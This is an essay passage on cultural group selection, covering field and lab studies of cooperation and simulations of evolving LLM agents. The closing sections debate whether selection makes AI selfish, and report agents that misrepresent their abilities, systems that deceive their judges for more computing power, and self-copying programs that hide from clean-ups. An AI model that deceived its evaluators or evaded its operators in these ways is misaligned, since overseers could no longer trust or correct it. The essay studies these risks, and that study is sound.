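Replacing a vague label with five claims lets researchers check each one separately. Richerson and colleagues think the evidence favours cultural group selection on all five. The last claim is the hardest to establish, since the same cooperative behaviour may have several causes.

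### Whom do Kenyan herders help?

If competition between cultural groups shaped people's norms, they should feel most obliged to help strangers who share their customs. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four peoples of northern Kenya who herd livestock and compete for pasture and water.

The researchers asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 statements about matters such as raiding, crime and family life. Nearly all of them also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing his animals. Each person heard only one version of the stories, with the stranger coming from the same clan, another clan of the same people, or another people.

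People were less likely to approve of helping when the groups' customs differed more. When the share of cultural variation that lies between two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance of approving the helpful act fell by almost half. If half of all the people in two equal-sized groups follow a custom, a share of 0.05 means that about 61% of one group and 39% of the other follow it, and a share of 0.15 means about 69% and 31%.

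Norms about raiding predicted the answers best, which fits the theory because raids are so deadly. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Custom encourages raids on other peoples but discourages raids on fellow Turkana, who number nearly a million. Warriors beat and fine comrades who act like cowards, so a selfish man can't simply leave the fighting to others.

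However, groups that live further apart also differ more in their customs (a correlation of 0.93), so the effects of distance and customs are hard to separate. Some critics of cultural group selection think people help strangers because human psychology evolved among people who expected to meet again. Handley and Mathew reply that helpfulness should then decrease with distance, but distance had no significant effect once they accounted for customs. They add that raiding norms, the best predictor, were less closely correlated with distance, at 0.63.

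Another possible explanation is that people create norms that benefit themselves. Handley and Mathew object that all four peoples would gain from ending raids against one another, yet the raids continue. But a group can punish its own members more easily than another group's. So a herder who would benefit from peace may still have reason to approve of raids if he expects the other side to continue them. This explains the boundary between peoples without assuming that groups with other norms died out.

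The study also measured what people consider right, not what they do. For *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011), the anthropologists Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace measured behaviour in 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India, using a public goods game and a test of how villagers shared salt. Behaviour differed between the villages about as much as it had between separate cultures in earlier studies. How people shared the salt was associated with their village's population and with how many adult sisters they had living there.

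This is a serious problem for studies that compare one village from each of several cultures and attribute the differences to culture. It affects Handley and Mathew's study less, because they sampled several groups within each people. Local conditions and inherited customs can both matter. Even between the two most different Kenyan peoples, almost four-fifths of the variation in customs lay within the groups.

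### Players who can change groups

In a laboratory experiment, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose between groups and watched which one grew (*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, 2006). In each of 30 rounds, 12 players chose between two public goods games. A player could contribute up to 20 tokens, and the researchers multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within the game. In one game, players could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target.

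In a group of 12, a player who contributes nothing when everyone else contributes everything gains about 17 tokens. Six tokens spent on punishment take away 18, so half of the other players can cancel the gain by spending about one token each.

| | With punishment | Without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players who chose it in the first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average earnings before round 5 | 36.7 | 42.6 |
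| Players who chose it in the last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution in the last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings in the last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

At first, players did better without punishment because it cost more than it brought in. If the experiment had stopped after four rounds, the group without punishment would have appeared more successful. Competition favoured cooperation only because the punishing group had time to establish it.

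Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023), repeated the experiment between 2019 and 2021 with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results from five laboratories met all the criteria for success that the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose punishment in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance. The main result is therefore fairly reliable in Europe, at least with these costs and payoffs.

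Punishment may not increase cooperation everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran public goods games in 16 places around the world. In some places, players punished generous contributors about as much as free riders, and punishment did not raise contributions. The option to punish helps a group only if its members use it against free riders.

Henrich considers the 2006 experiment a demonstration of cultural group selection. He points out that most newcomers to the punishing group raised their contributions in their first round there, and a majority punished somebody. The defectors in the earlier company example, by contrast, kept shirking after the blue firm hired them. The experiment is good evidence that migrants can adopt a group's norms quickly enough to preserve them. But the groups didn't found new groups, and the experimenters had supplied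 both sets of rules, so players only had to notice which game paid better.

In other experiments, groups compete directly. Mikael Puurtinen and Tapio Mappes found in *Between-group competition and human cooperation* that this competition raised contributions and intensified anger and guilt about breaking the cooperative norm. These feelings could have evolved through conflict between groups, or they could be an ordinary response to greater harm, since a free rider hurts his partners more when he makes them lose to a rival.

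*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* explains why laboratory experiments on group competition can't test every version of the theory. If cooperative customs spread through war, people may behave differently when their group faces a rival. If the customs spread because cooperative groups grow faster or attract imitators, people should follow them whether or not a rival is present. Finding no effect of competition in the laboratory would therefore count against the version based on war but not the others.

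### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

War can reward people for being generous to their own group and hostile to everyone else, a combination known as parochial altruism. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Jung-Kyoo Choi and Bowles modelled how it might evolve.

People in the model are either altruistic or selfish, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Altruism and hostility each put the individual at a disadvantage, because altruists help their own group at a loss to themselves and hostile people miss the chance to benefit from dealing with other groups. But hostile people make war more likely, and hostile altruists are willing to fight in it, so groups with many hostile altruists tend to win.

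Choi and Bowles found that neither altruism towards one's own group nor hostility towards outsiders would have spread alone under conditions they considered likely for early humans, but that the two could have evolved together. Their simulated populations tended to consist either mostly of hostile altruists, with frequent wars, or mostly of tolerant but selfish people, with groups mostly at peace. Bownds (2008) quotes an editor's summary of a later essay by Bowles, according to which generosity towards one's own group may have emerged "only in combination with hostility towards outsiders".

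The result depends on the assumption that only hostile altruists fight. But people may also defend their group without disliking its neighbours, or join a raid to get cattle. The model shows how war could have linked the two traits, but not that they must occur together.

Competition without violence can make people more trusting. In the Paris experiment with competing pairs, players became more trusting after meeting generous rivals. They couldn't attack a rival, and could improve their chances only by contributing more. In other species, too, contact between groups doesn't always lead to conflict. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* reports that neighbouring groups of bonobos can tolerate each other even when they differ in learned preferences for prey.

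Societies that organise more people also don't seem to treat their enemies consistently better or worse. Basava (2025) compared 73 societies in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* and found little or no relationship between indiscriminate killing in war and a society's population, levels of government or centralisation.

Some groups also make exceptions for outsiders whose help they need, even if those outsiders have different customs. Rendille herders in Handley and Mathew's study approved of helping the Samburu more often than of helping another Rendille clan, although the herders' own customs were closer to those of other Rendille. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and depend on good relations with their stronger neighbours. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out these norms by deliberating.

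## Simulated populations of AI agents

In experiments, researchers can copy an AI agent as often as they like and choose which copies survive, which they cannot do with companies or tribes. The agents run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers give the model the rules of a game in a written instruction, called a prompt, and the model replies with a move or a strategy for the whole game. These experiments can test premise 4 for AI agents, but only under rules the experimenters chose.

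### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would develop reputations of the kind Nowak modelled. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in random pairs. In each pair, one agent gives up as much as it likes and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents are paired twice, so nobody can repay a gift directly, but donors see how the recipient behaved in earlier rounds. The six richest agents then survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, write their own and join them for the next generation.

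After ten generations, cooperation had risen among agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It didn't rise reliably with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it fell with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Claude agents' strategies became more elaborate, and some considered how a recipient's past partners had treated others. When agents could give up some of their own resources to punish others, scores rose further with Claude but not with the other two. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

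These populations never competed with one another. An agent survived by being richer than others in its own population. This rule rewards agents that accept gifts and give nothing, unless donors refuse to help them. The rise in generosity with Claude is therefore evidence about reputation, not about selection between groups. The same rule also led to opposite trends with different models, so it doesn't favour generosity by itself.

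It isn't clear that selection caused the rise in generosity. If newcomers tended to write strategies that give away 5 percentage points more than the ones they read, average generosity would rise by 2.5 points per generation, because half the population is new each time. Over the experiment, it would rise by more than 22 points, even if the survivors were chosen at random. Biologists call this kind of copying bias a mutation bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge their design can't rule it out.

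### The Moran process and a cooperative bias

Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting the strategies first and copying them exactly. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) did this with four newer models, using a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into code. The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs.

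Selection followed a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population of constant size. At each step, one agent reproduces, with higher-payoff agents more likely to do so, and its copy replaces an agent picked at random. The copy inherits its parent's attitude (aggressive, cooperative or neutral) and draws a strategy from that attitude's set for each match. The process continues until all 12 agents have the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its initial share of the population.

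Zúñiga Bolívar tested each model with three prompt styles, for 12 combinations, and ran the process 500 times for each combination and starting population. In some conditions, every move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

| Starting population | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Without mistakes | With mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 2–27% | 14–40% |
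| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 12–65% | 52–77% |

In the balanced population without mistakes, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations, which Zúñiga Bolívar calls a cooperative bias. The neutral attitude won most often in the other two, but the neutral strategies in those cases cooperated with each other in almost every round, so these populations were cooperative too. Aggression did worse than chance in all 12 combinations, which is the more informative result.

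The payoffs of GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies explain why. With the plainest prompt, an aggressive strategy earned 1.08 points per round against a cooperative one, which earned 1.07. Aggression gained almost nothing because the cooperative strategies soon stopped cooperating with an aggressor. Two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3 points each per round. Even when eight of the 12 agents are aggressive, a cooperative agent averages 1.6 points and an aggressive one 1.0. Tit for tat works the same way, and this setting strongly favours it because a loss in the first round hardly matters over 1,000 rounds.

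Mistakes removed much of this advantage and made aggressive takeovers more common in all 12 combinations of the balanced population. When most agents were aggressive to begin with, three combinations, all with Google's models, ended in an aggressive takeover more often than chance would predict.

The result also depends on how well a model writes aggressive strategies. In one condition, the models criticised and rewrote their first drafts, which raised the share of aggressive takeovers in the balanced population from 2% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the rewritten aggressive strategies were far from constant defection. They cooperated only 16 percentage points less often than the cooperative ones, and earned 2.4 points per round against each other instead of 1.0.

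Zúñiga Bolívar found large differences between the companies' models but doesn't claim that training caused them. Each company's model also translated its own strategies into code, so the differences may partly reflect programming skill. The ranking also varies between studies. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, while its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative in Zúñiga Bolívar's study, but the two studies used different games as well as different model versions. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 agents running on GPT-4o itself played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in English, French and Hindi, and cooperation lasted through 100 generations of copied and mutated prompts.

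### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies larger groups, where reciprocity works less well. It simulates 512 users, each with an AI assistant that runs on one of three models and has either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. Beforehand, the models wrote 512 strategies for each attitude and game.

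The assistants played three games of 20 rounds each. One was a public goods game that doubled the group's contributions. In another, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third, players drew on a shared resource, such as a forest, that regrew unless they took too much. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

After every four games, each user compares payoffs with another user picked at random and may copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying is 50% if the two did equally well and 55% if the other user did better by a fifth of the possible range. Users who switch draw a new strategy from the matching set. Willis, Zhao and colleagues ran this simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. They measured welfare on a scale from the lowest possible total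 payoff (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Benefit above a threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Larger groups did much worse in all three games. The small-group results don't clearly favor the collective attitude either. Without selection, random changes would leave about half the users with each attitude, and the collective share exceeded half only in the shared resource game with groups of four. Welfare was high there partly because "selfish" Gemini strategies sustained the resource well in small groups.

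Willis, Zhao and colleagues think group selection probably explains the better results in small groups, because some of them consist entirely of collective users by chance. This can't be the whole explanation for the public goods game, because a contributor in a group of four gets back only half of what they put in, and random grouping doesn't make up for the rest. If chance groupings were the main cause, averaging payoffs over more games should also have weakened cooperation. But when the researchers raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, the share of collective users in groups of four stayed at 40% in the public goods game and fell only from 56% to 54% in the shared resource game.

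Reciprocity probably accounts for part of the difference. Gemini's collective strategies for the public goods game came closest to a rule of contributing only if all three other players had contributed in the previous round. Under that rule, a single free rider in a group of four loses everyone's contributions. In a group of 64, cooperation under the same rule would collapse at the first defection, and a more tolerant rule would give each player little reason to contribute. Each contributor in a group of 64 also gets back only about 3% of their contribution.

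Both this study and Zúñiga Bolívar's tested GPT-5.4 Mini, with opposite results. In the two-player games with the plainest prompt, its aggressive strategies took over only 2% of balanced populations. In groups of 64, its selfish strategies made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the threshold game. Zúñiga Bolívar asks whether population size or the method of selection explains the conflict. Population size can't explain why groups of 4 and 64 differ, since both belonged to populations of 512. The number of players in each game is a more likely cause, along with the much shorter games and the players' anonymity.

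When Willis, Zhao and colleagues strengthened selection by making users more sensitive to differences in payoff, the share of users with a collective attitude generally fell.

### The agent that pays least

The threat of a shared disaster gives agents another reason to cooperate. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, a fair share of 20 per player, they keep the rest of their money. Otherwise, they all lose everything with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1.

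Huynh and colleagues had five models play one another and used the payoffs to simulate selection. Agents copied whole models and were more likely to copy those that earned more. The outcome depended on the number of groups.

In a population of one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that often paid nothing in the last round. Suppose the chance of disaster is 90%, five players pay 20 units each and a Qwen player pays 18, leaving the pool 2 units short. The five have 20 units left and the Qwen player has 22, but each has only a 10% chance of keeping that money, so they can expect 2.0 and 2.2 units. By saving 2 units, the Qwen player has given up most of what it could expect to keep, yet it still does better than the rest of its group. At this level of risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games under selection, compared with 76% when the researchers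 picked models at random.

In a population of 30 agents that form groups of six at random, selection at moderate or high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always pays exactly its fair share. Groups without a Qwen player reach the target and keep 20 units per player, so Qwen, which makes its own groups miss the target, has richer competitors in other groups. At low risk, selection still favoured Qwen. Weakening selection or removing one of the models also changed the results.

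This is consistent with the finding that larger groups cooperate less, because Huynh and colleagues kept the group size at six and enlarged the population, whereas Willis, Zhao and colleagues enlarged the groups within a fixed population. Traulsen and Nowak's model also predicts that cooperation does best in many small groups, although its groups stay separate, while the groups in these simulations re-form at random.

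Neither experiment made whole groups reproduce. Huynh and colleagues cite a study by Luis Celiktemel and colleagues (2026) that compared selection on individuals with selection on groups. Prompts evolved to produce defection when individuals were selected but remained prosocial when groups were. We would expect this result if premise 4 fails under individual selection and holds under group selection.

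### Survival, courtship and rival teams

Other simulations look more like nature but provide less information about selection. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents on a grid where they could gather food, trade, attack one another or move. Each agent used a fixed amount of food per turn and died when it ran out.

| Food used per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
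|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure. Agents traded once every five turns under the mildest pressure, once every two at the peak, and about once every two and a half in the harshest game, which lasted only 20 turns. The drop in total trades under the harshest pressure therefore mostly reflects early deaths. Even at the peak, agents attacked each other twice as often as they traded. Only one setting was run more than once.

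In another run, food was easy to get and agents competed to reproduce. Eight could propose mating, and the other eight could accept or refuse. The agents made 17 attempts to reproduce, had three offspring and never attacked one another. Pasichnyk attributes the lack of attacks to the competition for mates, but this run also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions such as sending messages. The offspring inherited attributes such as strength and charisma, but not strategies, and the same model made every agent's decisions, so peaceful behaviour could not spread by selection.

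*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) gave its agents different moral dispositions in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. Over 20 runs in four settings, selfish agents did badly, while agents that cared about everyone or repaid help had the most stable results. The winning disposition varied with the setting, partly because judging other agents' morals took effort. Cooperation was less stable in an earlier evolutionary experiment, where agents evolved both cooperative and selfish personalities. Neuroscience News' *AI Personalities Evolve in Game Theory Experiment* reports that excessively cooperative groups didn't last.

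*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* tests the theory that repeated interactions and rivalry between groups together produce strong cooperation inside groups, though neither reliably sustains cooperation alone. Teams of agents compete in a large tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All the agents run on the same model with the same prompt, so they don't differ in any inherited trait that selection could favour. If rivalry makes them more cooperative, they are responding to their situation, as the players in the Paris experiment did.

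### Habit, reasoning or selection?

Cooperation in these experiments is evidence for the evolutionary argument only if it arose because selection removed less cooperative agents. Agents may also cooperate because their models learned to from human text or later training, or because they work out from the rules that cooperating benefits them.

Huynh and colleagues tested for habit by setting the chance of disaster to zero. Contributions to the pool then help nobody, so neither caution nor concern for others can explain them. The researchers also replaced phrases such as "climate account" with neutral wording, and in a further version added a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

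| Average payment at zero risk, out of 40 | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, with own payoff as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Under the original prompt, four of the five models paid even when the risk was zero and paying gained them nothing. Three of these mostly stopped once the prompt included a selfish goal, so the habit is strong but often depends on the prompt not specifying a goal. It also persisted when the risk was above zero. At a risk of 10%, players in a group that pays nothing can expect to keep 36 units each, compared with 20 if everyone pays a fair share. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units per player, even with the selfish goal. With that goal, only GPT-5.6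 Luna paid much less at low risk than at high risk.

Several models correctly identified which choice would earn more when the researchers asked them separately, but didn't make that choice in the game. Extreme caution could explain the payments at low risk, but not those at zero risk.

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) also found that, without any selection, some models behaved like egoists and others like altruists, and that rewording the prompt didn't change which were which. An experiment that starts with one of the altruistic models may therefore show cooperation in every generation, whatever the survival rule.

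Reasoning also affects how some models cooperate. *SODE* (2026) compared models that reason at length before answering with models trained mainly to follow instructions. When the prompt emphasised the long run, reasoning models cooperated more and defected later. In groups without persistent cooperators, the reasoning models' explanations tended to contain more words about defection, while the other models used more cooperative language.

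Some simulations limit the influence of the model's own habits by assigning each agent a strategy. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents chose between cheap and expensive meals, and always followed their assigned strategies correctly. When the prompt gave no explicit values for punishment, agents that started by defecting took over by the second round of evolution. This result mainly reflects the payoffs and the rule for changing strategies, rather than the model's own preferences.

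Zúñiga Bolívar, Willis, Zhao and colleagues, and Huynh and colleagues can isolate the effect of selection because they copied attitudes or models exactly and knew what chance alone would produce. Habit still influences their results because it shaped the strategies and moves available for selection. Vallinder and Hughes, by contrast, had the model write new strategies in every generation. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) similarly notes that simple programs copy whichever strategy earns most, while the language models in its simulations adapt by reading and rewriting text, so the norms that emerge depend on the model's biases and the wording of the prompt.

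Two changes to the donor game could help separate the possible causes of cooperation. One is to add a control in which a random half of the agents survives. Pilgrim and colleagues used such a control in their simulated market, where agents' answers tended to become longer and more accurate even without selection, though this could have been chance. The other is to remove the statement that the richest half will survive, which Vallinder and Hughes included in every prompt. If cooperation rose as much with random survivors, selection wouldn't be the cause. If it rose only when agents knew the survival rule, they would probably be reasoning about the rule. If agents didn't know the rule and cooperation rose under real selection but not with random survivors, that would be the best evidence that selection itself favours cooperation.

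## Whether AI systems evolve by selection

The experimenters in these simulations decided which agents left copies. Premise 5 is that AI systems outside the laboratory undergo the kind of selection that favours cooperative groups. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agrees that selection will shape AI systems but expects it to make them selfish.

### Competition between companies

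Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

To support the first claim, he describes how AI agents could come to meet Lewontin's conditions. Companies will give their agents different goals and limits, so the agents will vary. Some will do better than others, and companies with weaker designs will copy the stronger ones. Heredity is more reliable here than it is for a firm's routines, because a program can be copied exactly.

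Competition makes this selection strong. A company that refuses to let AI agents make decisions loses business to one that lets them, and a company that has gone months without correcting its agents stops checking them. New versions of an agent can also appear much faster than new human generations. Hendrycks imagines agents that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

He expects agents with weak rules to beat agents with strict ones. Suppose an agent instructed never to break the law earns its company €100 a day. Another agent, instructed only to avoid getting caught, earns €20 more through illegal shortcuts but has a 5% chance each day of a €200 fine. The fines average €10 a day, so the second agent is still €10 a day ahead, and other companies have a reason to copy it. If the fine were €500, the second agent would be €5 a day behind, and the law-abiding one would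 spread.

The example shows that selection doesn't favour selfishness in every environment. Hendrycks expects the first outcome to be more common because he thinks competition will also weaken safety measures. He also doubts that kinship or selection between groups would make AI agents altruistic towards people. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) put the conclusion more strongly, calling some misalignment (a mismatch between what AI systems pursue and what people want) "inevitable given natural selection".

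### Selection, training and design

Selection is only one of the processes that shape AI systems. Developers train a language model by gradient descent, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside it a little at a time to improve its score on the training task. A model can learn to help others at a loss to itself if helping scores well. Defectors can't prevent this by leaving more copies, because gradient descent adjusts a model without copying it. Developers also change systems deliberately, for example by adding a rule or a tool.

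Selection begins when several different systems exist and some of them leave more copies or successors than others.

| Process | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Gradient training | Whatever scores well on the training task |
| Deliberate design | What the developers want, as far as they know how to build it |
| Selection by people | Whatever leads people to keep, buy or copy a system |
| Selection without people | Whatever leads a system to make more lasting copies of itself |

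Selection and design can push a trait in opposite directions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) uses a form of the Price equation that separates selection from changes between parent and offspring. Suppose half of all AI systems score 60 for helpfulness and half score 40, and the less helpful ones leave 1.5 times as many successors. Selection alone would lower the average from 50 to 48. If developers also make each successor 10 points more helpful than its predecessor, the average rises to 58. Design can therefore outweigh selection, but only if developers make this correction in every generation.

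*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a programmer can choose gradient descent over an evolutionary algorithm as a tool, but can't choose whether evolution happens in the world. It explains that whichever code ends up existing more has been selected, however it was produced. That is true, but it leaves open how strong the selection is compared with training and design.

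Some changes in AI agents' behavior look like selection but have another cause. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zonghao Ying and colleagues in which AI agents bid for contracts. The agents rewrote their own instructions, came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts. This change didn't require honest agents to be eliminated.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Who does the selecting matters as much as whether selection happens. *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment that determines which ones persist, and human control erodes. The paper reports that selfish replication in such environments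 reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

In a reply to the paper, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses the paper's examples, which include Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Tierra is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Nobody tells the programs what to do, and parasites evolve, followed by parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems.

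Müller and colleagues think systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine are moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the programming problems, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. By the definitions above he is right, since the machine fits the breeder scenario, although the breeding happens very fast.

Biology offers two reasons to doubt that breeders can stay in control. The first is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 self-copying programs are spreading across the internet and 10 of them can hide. A clean-up that deletes 99% of the visible programs and 10% of the hidden ones leaves about 10 visible and 9 hidden. Hidden programs have gone from 1% of the population to almost half. The clean-up also cut the population from 1,000 to 19, so it was still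 worth doing, but repeating it will achieve less.

The second reason is that people will select AI systems for intelligence, which may help the systems deceive their breeders and escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the announcement by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, points out that animal breeders selected for traits that did not affect their ability to control the animals. Higher milk yield, for example, does not help a cow escape.

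### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Simon Friederich, also a philosopher, had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They think even alien life would probably be selfish and hungry for power if it evolved by natural selection. But evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents with foresight direct it. In their view, AI systems are domesticated. Like dogs and maize, they meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but people decide which ones reproduce and can choose the docile ones.

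Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the argument, points out that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 after competing with other models in nature. People built both and decided to release them. Customers mostly want accurate and friendly systems, so a company whose chatbot behaves dangerously has a commercial reason to change it.

Müller and colleagues, quoted by Boudry, object that this account assumes a single breeder. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers. Some users will select for systems that hold people's attention, get past filters or attack computers, even if the original company selected for docility. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred plants and animals without central direction, and often without any plan. Breeders with different goals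 should make it less likely that all AI systems evolve towards the same selfish type.

Boudry is right that selection by many human breeders is still not blind selection. But the breeder scenario is less reassuring once it includes people who breed AI systems for harm. He accepts that the results may be as bad as cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive, and argues only that the harm would come from human intentions.

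The two sides also disagree about whether intelligence brings a desire to escape. Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for ability for decades, and they now play far better than any person but are no harder to control. However, a chess program can only choose chess moves. An agent that writes code and uses the internet has many more opportunities to get around its operators, so chess programs are weak evidence about such agents.

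In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that evolution by some form of selection doesn't by itself imply selfishness. He thinks dangerous drives would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He does expect accident or malice to cause some AI systems to go feral eventually, meaning that they would reproduce without human supervision. He compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without causing a catastrophe, and adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The parasite comparison is subject to the bias Rönn described, since we mostly observe hosts that survived.

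Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to check individual systems instead of arguing about AI in general. They list five properties:

- the system can create new copies or instances of itself;
- its instructions, memories or code persist from one version to the next;
- something alters them, such as rewriting or further training;
- some versions do better than others, for example in benchmarks or on the market;
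- the system has access to an outside environment, such as a web browser or rented computers.

The middle three are close to Lewontin's heredity, variation and differential reproduction, and many commercial AI systems already have them with human help. To leave the breeder scenario, a system would need the first and last. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's lineage, so that regulators can tell when a changing product has become an evolving population.

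### Can people tell which systems to copy?

Domestication works only if breeders can recognise the traits they want. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a version of this issue in his April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He complained that Hendrycks had drawn an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first, and can offer the systems contracts that reward good work, as employers do. If the systems shirked completely, people would stop investing in them.

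Harris's model has the first feature. People control a system's fitness, which is the amount of computing power they give to its successors, but the system designs those successors. A system that does well today may design poor successors. Suppose system A triples its share of computing power in the first generation, its successors double theirs in the second, and later ones only maintain it. System B's lineage doubles its share every generation, so it eventually overtakes A's.

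| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of A's lineage | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Computing power of B's lineage | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a lineage its lineage exponent, which here is 1 for A and 2 for B. Average fitness doesn't have to rise in his model. If every system designs a single successor that is worse than itself, people have nothing better to choose. But if the highest fitness the systems can reach is finite, and each system has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself, fitness approaches that maximum because good designs never disappear. A company that keeps its best model running comes close to meeting the condition about locked copies.

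High fitness in AI systems is good for people only if people reward the right thing. Suppose that judges score AI systems by talking to them. An honest system with an ability of 80 scores 80, while a system with an ability of 75 gains 10 points by misleading the judges, scores 85 and so receives more computing power. Harris shows that if deception adds to fitness in this way, evolution favours systems that are both capable and deceptive. He suggests basing reproduction on performance in objective tasks, where the honest system would win by 80 to 75.

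In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that current systems deceive anyone in the evolutionary sense. He argues that a moth's misleading wing pattern helps its genes to spread, whereas nothing about a language model's future depends on how well it deceives its users. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that struggle to survive. On this view, a model that writes something deceptive is continuing the kind of story that people often write.

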